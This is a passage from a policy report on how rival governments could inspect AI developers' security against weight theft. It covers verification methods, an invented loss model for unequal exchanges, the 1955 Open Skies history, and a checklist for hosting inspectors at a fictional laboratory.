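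Whistleblowing and interviews are the methods that are ready soonest, and they could reveal an unlogged copy of the weights that no proof would detect. But they are particularly dangerous in a security inspection, because if employees could report directly to a rival government, its intelligence service could easily meet potential recruits. Employees should report to domestic auditors instead, although the rival would then have to trust the auditors to pass on bad news.

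Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in their MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. But inspectors could visit data centres and install cameras almost immediately, and limits on the data flowing in and out of groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing technology. Those limits were meant to prevent large training runs across several sites while still letting a model answer customers, so a limit meant to prevent theft might have to be much lower.

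Scher and Thiergart also thought that engineers could probably take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and monitor it. MIRI's March 2026 summary still called such a monitor a proposed design. It also repeated the judgement that simple versions of sealed model tests would probably be available soon, but that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a determined state.

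Two surveys from later in 2026 suggest that commercial products remain incomplete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can rely on it. The survey considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant product because the sealed area is on the AI chip itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell sealed computing but don't offer it through their main services for running AI models.

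The US–Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues also describes some of the methods as more mature than others, and discusses how the two countries could develop them through research that both trust. The forecast by Harack and colleagues is more hopeful, but it doesn't really contradict MIRI, because a method can be unready today and still be achievable within a few years.

All this work is mainly about how states train and use AI, so its estimates apply only loosely to a developer's defences. Checking a log or a network map should be easier than checking a training run. But research on chips won't help with most of the bottom half of the table, where the missing facts aren't stored on any computer.

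### Filterability

To be filterable in Daley's sense, a method must separate the answer from the surrounding secrets and let the inspected state check what happens to its data. He wants a technical body to test how much each method leaks, including when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other information.

Repeated questions can defeat a device that only ever answers yes or no. Ten such answers can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, because

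$$2^{10}=1{,}024$$

An inspector could ask whether Larkfield's alarm threshold was above 512 megabytes, then, depending on the answer, whether it was above 256 or 768, and find it to the nearest megabyte in ten questions. The governments should therefore set the questions before the first visit and use the same ones each time.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that a whole inspection system could resist a hostile state. Even a perfect barrier couldn't control what a rival's intelligence service inferred by combining the answers with what it already knew.

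*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) demonstrates part of what Daley wants. It describes a sealed AI service that has to declare what it sends out. The contents of the messages that an outside receiver captured matched the service's declarations. In one case the service reported on an investigation without repeating the secret involved. However, the AI itself had selected what to black out, so the declaration would have shown the user any mistake but not prevented it.

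As in the test with dummy weights, the rival would learn from a bad result that a route exists. Larkfield could reduce this risk by running the sealed check privately beforehand and repairing whatever it found. In warhead inspections, a rehearsal would help a country trying to pass off fakes, which is a good reason not to allow one. At Larkfield, a rehearsal would often improve the real defences, though it might also teach staff which weaknesses the check misses.

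### Monitoring equipment as a way in

A state that has read about the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's cameras will hesitate to attach a rival's equipment to its most valuable computers. The equipment might copy the weights, and the people who install and repair it would have a reason to enter the server room.

One safeguard, which Kowitt and colleagues take from earlier warhead research, is for the inspecting state to supply several identical devices. The host takes apart all but two, and the inspection uses those two interchangeably. If the inspecting state supplies $n$ devices, the chance that it gets away with a malicious substitution is

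$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}$$

With ten devices, this is about 2%. But the formula assumes that the inspecting state has doctored two devices and needs both to survive, as it might if it wanted to falsify results that the host would compare. A single doctored device could be enough to steal a secret, and it would survive 20% of the time. Even if the host destroyed it, the host would learn of the trick only if its engineers recognised the alteration. They could probably do so with 500 large components, but not with a chip that contained millions of tiny ones.

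Cankaya's design relies more on watching what the equipment sends. The developer receives a copy of everything that leaves a monitoring device. Since the correct hash depends only on the traffic, the developer can compute it independently and notice any extra data. A gateway is meant to erase messages hidden in the physical signal. Guards and inspectors with different backgrounds would watch one another, because a spy who couldn't get data out through the cable might recruit one of them.

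Cankaya also argues that spies who must stay hidden are easier to stop, since a single mistake could expose them. The argument applies better to repeated cheating than to theft. A state that wants a model's weights may need to succeed only once, and catching it afterwards won't recover them. Cankaya acknowledges that the state could also practise on a copy of the monitoring system until it had a reliable attack.

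The design creates another target by requiring the developer to keep the original records in case the inspectors ask for them. For traffic monitoring, those records would include customers' conversations and business secrets that the developer might otherwise have deleted. A thief could steal the archive without touching the foreign equipment. The agreement should therefore set a date after which inspectors can no longer request a record and the developer may delete it.

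Larkfield's government could start with the simplest equipment, such as a meter on a slow link to a model that is locked away. Its own technicians could install the device while the inspectors watched, and if it failed, they could replace it instead of letting anyone repair it on site. Larkfield should keep the sealed room separate from its working network and bring in only copies of the records the inspectors had selected. A hidden function in the room's computers could then reach those records, but not the machines that hold the weights.

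## Making the exchange fair when one side can exploit more

Two governments could install the same equipment, ask the same questions and admit the same number of inspectors, yet one could still lose much more than the other. Equal rights suited New START because a warhead count was about as useful to the United States as to Russia. The harm from an AI security inspection, however, depends on what the rival can do with the answers.

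A rival with better hackers can steal a model using vaguer hints about the developer's security, and the developer loses more if its model is better than the rival's. A country that already publishes a lot about its developers reveals less new information during an inspection than a secretive one does. A weakness that takes months to fix also gives the rival months to use it.

### Ten findings each

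Suppose states A and B inspect one laboratory each, and each visit reveals ten findings. B's hackers have a 20% chance of exploiting any one finding before A's laboratory repairs it. A's hackers are less skilled and have a 5% chance. One success is enough to copy the model weights, which are worth 100 to A and 60 to B. If the findings are independent, A's expected loss is

$$100\times(1-0.8^{10})\approx89$$

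and B's is

$$60\times(1-0.95^{10})\approx24$$

These numbers are invented. They also leave out what the thief gains, which would widen the gap.

Hacking skill accounts for more of the gap than the value of the weights does. If B's weights were also worth 100, B would expect to lose 40. If they were still worth 60 but A's hackers were as good as B's, B would expect to lose 54.

For A's loss to fall to B's level, B's chance of exploiting each finding, $p$, would have to satisfy

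$$100\times\left(1-(1-p)^{10}\right)=24.1$$

which gives a $p$ of about 2.7%, less than a seventh of what it was. Showing B fewer findings helps less than one might expect, because the first few do most of the damage. With five findings instead of ten, A would still expect to lose 67.

A could also repair weaknesses before B hears about them. If every repair works, A has to fix nine of the ten, since one unrepaired weakness leaves it with an expected loss of 20 and two leave it with 36. If A attempts all ten repairs and some fail, about 86% have to work. Fast repairs can also substitute for secrecy. If repairs normally take 60 days and B's 20% chance of exploiting a weakness builds up steadily over that time, A would have to finish them in about a week instead.

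If both sides repair nine findings before disclosure, A's expected loss falls to 20 and B's to 3. Both are much safer, and the gap shrinks from 65 to 17. But A's loss is now almost seven times B's, up from less than four times. A government that cares mainly about its own safety should welcome the repairs, but one that cares about its losses relative to the other side's might still object.

Real findings aren't independent. The losses would be smaller if a single defense blocked several of them, and larger if one finding made another easier to exploit.

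### The open country and the closed one

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about an unequal exchange of this kind in 1955. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed that each country give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let it photograph them from the air. He said this would guard against surprise attack and prepare the way for disarmament, according to the speech text in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, but the idea eventually led to the 1992 Open Skies Treaty.

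Khrushchev answered at the buffet that afternoon. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) describes his reaction as "100 percent negative". He said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information that each side's intelligence services already had, and would leave the weapons where they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in wartime.

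Khrushchev's son Sergei later gave another reason in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. His father feared the West might be tempted to attack if it saw how weak the Soviet Union was. Eisenhower had given Khrushchev a brochure of sample photographs, including one of a man reading a newspaper in his yard. The brochure convinced Khrushchev to keep American planes out. Western leaders, meanwhile, suspected he was hiding something dangerous. This is a son's recollection, but it fits what Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, said about inspections three decades later.

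Eisenhower thought the United States had little to lose. The day before his speech, he told the British prime minister that the Russians already knew where American installations were, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955). He said an official American report had even included a map of Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs, and called it "a perfect bomber's map". Anyone could hire a private plane and photograph almost the whole country, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) noted, whereas American pictures of the Soviet interior were patchy. The magazine concluded that the exchange "would not be an equal bargain".

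American leaders knew this. In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg quotes Eisenhower as saying that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". Trachtenberg thinks the administration expected a refusal and treated much of its arms control policy as public relations. The CIA's *Task Force on President's Proposal* (1955) records that within a month of the speech, American intelligence agencies had a task force studying how the plan would affect their work.

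The offer may still have been partly sincere. Eisenhower could have believed that it would make war less likely while also noticing that it suited his own side. A week after the speech, he told his National Security Council that he had offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan if Khrushchev would accept his. Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

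Despite the refusal, the United States began photographing Soviet territory from U-2 spy planes on 4 July 1956, less than a year after Geneva. But it made only about two dozen such flights before the Soviets shot one down in 1960, and regular authorised flights would have photographed much more.

### Who would have more to lose today?

Neither the United States nor China clearly fits either role. American companies lead in AI, though probably by months rather than years, so their unreleased weights are worth more to a thief. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so nobody needs to steal them, though China's unreleased models and research would also be worth protecting. The United States is now the more closed country about its models, but its developers reveal more about how they run their security, partly because California law requires it. American inspectors in China might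 therefore learn more than Chinese inspectors would in America.

No public evidence shows that either country's hackers are four times as likely to succeed as the other's. Both countries have formidable intelligence services, and the Chinese-linked group Buckeye apparently thought American hacking tools were good enough to reuse. If the two countries are about equally skilled, most of the imbalance comes from the difference in the value of their models, and it could shrink or reverse if China's models caught up.

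Washington's main public complaint this year has been about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models this way (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). His memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts used to avoid detection, Alper and Khanna reported for Reuters. In July Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" when distillation became theft (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). In September American agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations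 against China* (2026).

Some evidence supports these accusations. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites Google's account of similar attempts to copy its Gemini models. It also says that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. Much of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused.

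China's government rejects the charge, but its ministries have given different answers. The foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. That defense disputes whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happened. The ministry also accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise presents Kratsios's memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

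Distillation doesn't require breaking into a laboratory, so an inspector's notes would hardly help with it. It shows that Chinese companies want American models' capabilities, but it is weak evidence of whether China's government would use an inspection to steal weights. It might also make a released model's weights slightly less worth stealing, since a competitor can get part of the benefit by querying the model.

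The two governments also accuse each other of ordinary hacking. In 2015 Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

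Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have said publicly whether it would let the other inspect its AI developers' security. China's commerce ministry has said that China would discuss AI on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". Beijing would probably see an American demand for special protection, however well justified, as another attempt to hold China back, and many people in Washington would see a Chinese demand for identical access as a request for help with theft.

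### Ways to even out the exchange

The table applies some possible remedies to the example with ten findings.

| Remedy | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 24 | A has little reason to agree |
| A reveals one finding and B reveals ten | 20 | 24 | B learns almost nothing about A's security |
| Each reveals two findings as a first stage | 36 | 6 | Further stages bring the losses back up |
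| Each repairs nine findings before the other hears of them | 20 | 3 | It fails if the rival's own inspectors made the findings |
| B makes concessions worth 32.5 to A | 57 | 57 | The two sides have to agree on a price |
| Inspectors visit only laboratories above a threshold | 89 | 24, or nothing | A high threshold may cover only A's laboratory |

Unequal quotas would be very hard to defend in public, even though they look fair in the table. B's leaders would have to explain why foreigners could examine their laboratory ten times as thoroughly as B could examine A's. They would also have much less assurance that A was keeping its promises, and getting that assurance was the reason for the agreement.

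Staged access has a precedent. In January 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed starting with a few inspectors and small "test strips" in each country, then building up to 30,000 to 40,000 inspectors. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the Soviets would "never, never agree" to the full system, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). He suggested that perhaps a thousand inspectors could watch the bombers and missiles that would carry out an attack. By that summer the United States was hinting that it would begin by photographing a token area, but the Soviets did not respond directly.

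Starting small would make an AI exchange safer only if A used the time between visits to reduce its risk. If A reveals two findings at a time over five visits, and B has the same 20% chance of exploiting each, A's total expected loss is still 89. Between visits, however, A might learn to make repairs faster, or refuse the next stage if it caught B misusing what it learned in the last one. B could respond by behaving well until the most valuable visit.

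Delayed reports are more promising because both sides can follow the same rule and the weaker defender still benefits more in absolute terms. But like penetration tests, they have to come from domestic or neutral testers.

Governments can also offset an imbalance with a concession unrelated to inspections. In the 1950s, the Soviet condition for discussing overflights was a limit of 1.5 million on each side's armed forces. The United States had suggested a similar ceiling in 1952, confident that Moscow would refuse, and was embarrassed when Moscow accepted in 1955. The limit would have forced the United States to abandon or strip its overseas bases. The magazine's analysis blamed Washington for increasing Moscow's demands by telling everyone how badly it wanted the flights. A government that publicly insists it must inspect its rival's laboratories could make the same mistake.

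In the example B should compensate A, but between the United States and China the compensation might go the other way. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept an agreement to slow AI development that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain limits on both countries. Washington would then be giving up a threat rather than offering China a new benefit, which might be easier to defend at home. But China would have reason to doubt the bargain, because the United States could renew the threat later.

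Inspecting only the most advanced laboratories would put fewer companies' secrets at risk, but would concentrate visits on those with the most valuable weights. A threshold based on a model's ability would also affect the leading side most. If each government instead named its top two laboratories, both would have the same number to inspect. They could leave out models whose weights are already public.

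Keeping military work off the inspected systems would also help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware. They meant this to govern military AI, but inspectors could also use the distinction to avoid a developer's military secrets. Separation wouldn't reduce the risk to the commercial weights.

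It is probably best for both sides to follow the same rule, repairing flaws before disclosing them, and then bargain over any remaining imbalance. Equal rules are easier to defend than unequal quotas, and the side with more to lose can protect itself by repairing flaws faster.

### Does a leader ever gain by accepting?

A leader can gain from an inspection if its rival could probably steal the weights anyway. Suppose B's spies already have a 50% chance of doing so, which gives A an expected loss of 50 without any visit. To prepare for inspectors, A repairs nine of its ten weaknesses, and this cuts the spies' chance to 30%. The inspectors report the one remaining weakness, which B has a separate 20% chance of exploiting. A's expected loss is now

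$$100\times(1-0.7\times0.8)=44$$

A is better off by 6, even if it learns nothing useful about B.

However, A could have repaired the nine weaknesses without inviting anyone. Its expected loss would then have been 30, and admitting inspectors would have added 14. The repairs count as a benefit of the visit only if A would otherwise have put them off. That is plausible for a company in a race, but its government could also order the repairs and send domestic auditors to check them.

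If A would have made the repairs anyway, B's promises have to be worth at least 14 to A. They might be if A wants to slow its own AI development but is afraid to do so alone. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only when each country is confident that the other is also holding back. According to Goldstein and Salib, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slower pace by October 2026. Inspections would be worth more to a leading country that took this advice than to one that only wanted to stay ahead. However, checking that China's laboratories are secure would not show that they had slowed down.

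The leading side can sometimes get part of the benefit of inspections without opening its laboratories. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs for nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Americans would be safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon without permission, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An American developer could similarly publish a good way to secure stored model weights, and Chinese developers could use it to keep out criminals. Washington would not know whether they had adopted it, but would have given away very little.

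Khrushchev worried about revealing weakness, but a state that is ahead must also consider how its rival would react to learning the size of its lead. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might attack because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if that belief is wrong. Inspectors who came to check locks and alarms might see enough of a laboratory's computers and staff to encourage such a belief. They might also find the lead smaller than their government had feared, which would make an attack less likely.

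## Preparing the site, hosting the visit and checking for misuse

How much a rival learns from a visit depends partly on what the host does in the months before it and the days after. In 1990 the Pentagon set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program to help American sites prepare for foreign inspectors without giving away secrets. Most of its methods would suit an AI developer. But the U.S. Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Treaties Involving Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2019) included a rule for Russian visits under New START that "inspectors may not view normal security procedures". That rule would not suit an AI developer, because those procedures are what the inspectors come to see.

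### Surveying the site and repairing it

The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) sets out who helps a site prepare. Trained teams advise the site when its managers ask. The National Security Agency assists with computer security, and the Defense Intelligence Agency analyses published literature and imagery, presumably to show what outsiders could learn without a visit. Companies with no defence work can also get advice if the Pentagon approves, though they may have to pay.

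If a government offers help only on request, the developer with the worst security may be the last to ask. A government that signs an AI agreement should therefore require a survey of every developer that inspectors might visit.

The Air Force's current method for nuclear inspections is simple enough for AI developers to copy. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026), each unit at risk lists what a visit could expose and rates the threat to each item. Headquarters keeps the results in a database, along with each programme's location and a contact. Such a database would be valuable to a spy, so an AI developer should keep its own survey of these risks on its premises, on a computer with no connection to the network the survey describes.

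Larkfield, the fictional laboratory, should start by repairing the faults it already knows about. If the agreement freezes Larkfield's settings once notice of a visit arrives, the laboratory has to finish the repairs before then. Dated repair records would help inspectors tell a lasting improvement from one made just for the visit. Larkfield should add whatever it can't repair in time, such as a badly sited building, to the list of things to protect through covers and sampling.

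It should have those covers ready all year. Nuclear inspectors in the United States can ask to see an undeclared location with 2 to 24 hours' notice, and occasionally less. The Department of the Air Force warns that ordinary security may not protect secrets at such short notice.

### Rehearsing the theft as well as the visit

American rehearsals mostly tested whether sites could follow the rules on time. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* described a June 1988 practice run for an operation involving 200 people in 19 time zones. Preparing the rocket-motor plant at Magna for Soviet monitors took up much of its managers' attention for nearly seven months, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barksdale Prepares for Russian Inspections* reported that before New START took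 effect, mock inspectors at a Louisiana air base examined three B-52 bombers, their weapons and several empty hangars.

Larkfield also needs to find out how much its inspection plan would help a thief. Domestic testers could play the inspectors, follow the plan and write up their notes. Two equally skilled teams of hackers would then try to steal dummy weights, one with the notes and one without. If the team with the notes took two days and the other took three weeks, the plan would reveal too much. Larkfield could repeat the exercise with parts of the notes removed to find out which details mattered most. AI agents could make these repetitions fairly cheap. The testers' notes would be as dangerous as real inspectors' notes, so Larkfield should destroy them afterwards.

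### Escorts, staff and devices

At Magna, American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as General Lajoie told the local press. The U.S. Air Force also required continuous escort for Russian inspectors. It told bases to choose experienced, mature escorts and recommended keeping a pool of trained ones. National escorts worked alongside local ones who knew the site.

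Larkfield could similarly pair a government official who knows the agreement with an engineer who understands the network. The engineer would be more likely than the official to notice when an inspector was asking about a cable to learn about an alarm. Since the inspectors will spend days with this engineer, Larkfield should choose someone who has no access to the weights.

Everyone who might meet an inspector needs to know what the inspectors are entitled to check and who will answer their questions. In the British trial inspections that Tucker describes, hosts learned that when they didn't know an answer, it was better to find out and reply later than to give a wrong or incomplete one. They also met the inspectors twice a day to deal with problems. Similar meetings would give Larkfield regular chances to correct an honest mistake before it looked like a lie.

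American bases let Russian inspectors use the base shop and the officers' club, and their hosts could arrange sightseeing. Larkfield should keep social contact to a minimum, because its visitors will learn which employees can access the weights. Inspectors could interview staff identified by job title, with an escort present, and eat and sleep off site. An employee might not admit to a problem in front of an escort, which is another reason to let staff speak privately to domestic auditors.

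Inspectors should leave their phones, watches and laptops outside. At Magna, American officials examined the Soviets' prefabricated monitoring buildings at the airport before letting them onto the site, but a modern laptop is much harder to check. Larkfield could supply computers that have never been connected to its network and load them with copies of the records the inspectors are entitled to read. Equipment that stays on site after a visit needs the stricter safeguards described earlier.

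One escort's only job should be to log, with times, every question the inspectors ask, every document or screen they see, and every object they handle. Both sides can check the log at the evening meeting. Without the log, Larkfield would have to guess what to change after the visit, and any later argument about misconduct would depend on people's memories.

### The night after they leave

Larkfield should debrief its escorts and the staff the inspectors interviewed on the day the visit ends, before they discuss it with each other. Under New START, American bases had seven days to submit a report. After a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, the Air Force's specialists would also have assessed whether the visit had harmed security. Seven days is too long for an AI developer, because a rival with good AI might need less than a day to use its notes from the visit.

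That night, Larkfield should replace any passwords, keys and account names that the inspectors could have seen. Over the next week it can change alarm thresholds, staff rotas and request forms. Moving machines and rerouting connections will take longer, so staff should watch those parts of the network more closely in the meantime. Domestic auditors should confirm that no change weakened a protection Larkfield had promised to keep.

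Staff should also search the rooms the inspectors used, before and after the visit, with someone from the inspectorate present. If they find a device, they will then have better evidence than Iran offered when it said inspectors had chips in their shoes.

### What misuse might look like

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2021), which oversees security at American defence contractors, tells contractors' staff to report business contacts who ask about co-workers, job duties or anything outside an agreement's scope. Some of those questions are legitimate in a security inspection. For example, an inspector may ask how many people can approve copying the weights, but should not ask which of them have money problems. Escorts need the written plan to tell which questions are legitimate.

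Under New START, escorts reported any suspicions to the base's treaty officer, who told the head of the escort team. The reports also went to base security and the Air Force's investigators. One odd question usually means little, but if different inspectors ask about the same backup server on three visits, and the server has nothing to do with any of Larkfield's promises, someone may have told them to ask about it.

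Larkfield would need professionals to help it judge such things. Even the American inspection agency had trouble finding enough of them at first. In Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*, Scott Ritter recalls that a senior FBI agent asked him to help set up the agency's counterintelligence programme when he knew "practically next to nothing" about the subject.

Approaches to staff may come months after a visit, perhaps as a job offer or an invitation to a conference. AI engineers get plenty of those anyway, so Larkfield could ask staff to report all such offers and invitations year-round, then compare the numbers for staff who met the inspectors and colleagues in similar jobs who didn't. If the first group started getting many more approaches after a visit, that would be a reason to investigate, though with small groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

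A later break-in that uses a weakness from the inspectors' notes looks damning, but a match is likely even if the intruder never saw them. Suppose the inspectors recorded 40% of Larkfield's weaknesses, and an unconnected intruder exploits three at random. The chance that at least one is in the notes is

$$1-0.6^3\approx0.78$$

If an intruder chose weaknesses at random, the chance that all three would be in the notes is only about 6%, so a complete match would be more suspicious than a partial one. But inspectors and hackers both tend to find the easiest weaknesses first, so the actual chance of a complete match is higher.

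### Tracing a leak without lying

Spies have long traced leaks by giving each reader of a document a copy with a different false detail and seeing which detail turns up. Larkfield could do the same with its network map, putting a different invented server on the inspectors' copy and on each copy held by its auditors and suppliers. If an intruder went looking for the server invented for the inspectors' copy, the leak probably came from that copy.

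However, giving inspectors a false map may breach the agreement if the agreement requires the host to answer honestly. A competent team would also probably discover that the server didn't exist, because inspectors learned from the British trials to look for evidence that corroborated whatever the host told them. Larkfield would then have to explain why it had lied, and the inspectors would have reason to doubt everything else on the map.

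The governments could agree in advance that each map may contain a few decoys that have no bearing on any promise. Larkfield would seal a list of the decoys before the visit and open it if a dispute arose. This would be honest, but it would also alert a thief to watch for decoys.

A better method is to give inspectors true details and change them afterwards. When Larkfield moves a server after a visit, it can leave an empty machine with an alarm at the old address. It can also put an alarm on a retired account name. This avoids lying to the inspectors, and anyone who goes straight to the old address is probably using information from before the move.

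Suppose investigators initially think there is a 20% chance that an intruder used the inspectors' notes. An intruder with the notes has a 50% chance of trying the old address, and one without them has a 1% chance. If the alarm goes off, the probability that the intruder had the notes rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.01}\approx0.93$$

These numbers are invented, and the 1% is optimistic if former employees or suppliers also knew the address. Larkfield should therefore prefer details that few people besides the inspectors had seen.

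Even a 93% chance that the intruder had the notes doesn't show who the intruder was. A third country might have stolen them from the inspectorate, or from Larkfield's own record of the visit. The inspecting state could truthfully say that it didn't order a theft and still be responsible for a careless leak. The evidence may also be hard to publish, because explaining how the alarm worked would help the next intruder avoid it. Governments will usually have to decide how to respond while still unsure who was responsible.

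### Responding without ending the agreement

Greco warned that using inspections for other purposes creates distrust that can eventually undermine an arms control agreement. False accusations of misuse can do the same, and a host that wants to stop inspections has an incentive to make them. The table lists suggested limits on the usual responses to make them harder to use as a pretext.

| Response | When it might be justified | How the host could abuse it | Possible limit |
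|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | An inspector asks questions outside the plan | Collect trivial complaints to justify leaving | Each complaint must cite the joint record of the visit |
| Expulsion | An inspector approaches staff or hides a device | Remove the most capable inspectors one by one | A yearly cap and a quick replacement |
| Reduced access | Someone has misused a particular kind of information | Use an old leak to hide a new weakness | The host must offer another way to check the same promise |
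| Suspension | Strong evidence links a theft to a visit | Stop the checks in order to start cheating | Visits resume after 90 days unless both states agree otherwise |

Expulsion has a clear precedent. Greco explains that under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a host that found an inspector had broken the rules could require the inspector's government to remove that person from its list. The host didn't have to prove espionage to anyone else. A rule like this makes it easy to deal with one bad inspector quietly, but expulsions need a cap for the same reason that refusals do. Expulsion also can't undo what the inspector has already learned, so Larkfield would still have to make its changes.

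Reducing access is probably the best response to a suspected leak, because the restriction can apply only to the material involved. If the evidence suggests that someone misused the network map, Larkfield could still give inspectors an answer by letting them read the next map only in a sealed room, or by having a program check it for them.

Suspending inspections is the most dangerous option, since each government will suspect the other of having wanted it all along. Domestic audits should continue during a suspension, and their results should go to both governments. No rule can force a state to readmit inspectors, as Russia showed with New START, but a fixed end date would at least show which side was refusing to resume.

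### A checklist for the host

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| All year | List what a visit could expose, and keep the list off the network |
| All year | Repair known faults and record the dates |
| All year | Have staff report unusual approaches, so that there is something to compare later ones with |
| Before notice arrives | Rehearse the visit, then test how much the notes would help a thief |
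| Before notice arrives | Train escorts who have no access to the weights |
| Once notice arrives | Freeze the settings, put up the agreed covers and brief the staff |
| On arrival | Keep inspectors' devices outside and supply computers that have never touched the network |
| During the visit | Escort inspectors everywhere and record what they ask, see and handle |
| During the visit | Meet twice a day, correct mistakes and check the record together |
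| The same night | Debrief staff, search the rooms and replace exposed passwords and keys |
| Within a week | Change thresholds, rotas and request forms, and set alarms on old addresses and accounts |
| In the following months | Have auditors check the changes, and compare any intrusion or approach with the record |
| If misuse seems likely | Preserve the evidence, choose the narrowest response that deals with the problem, and set a date to review it |
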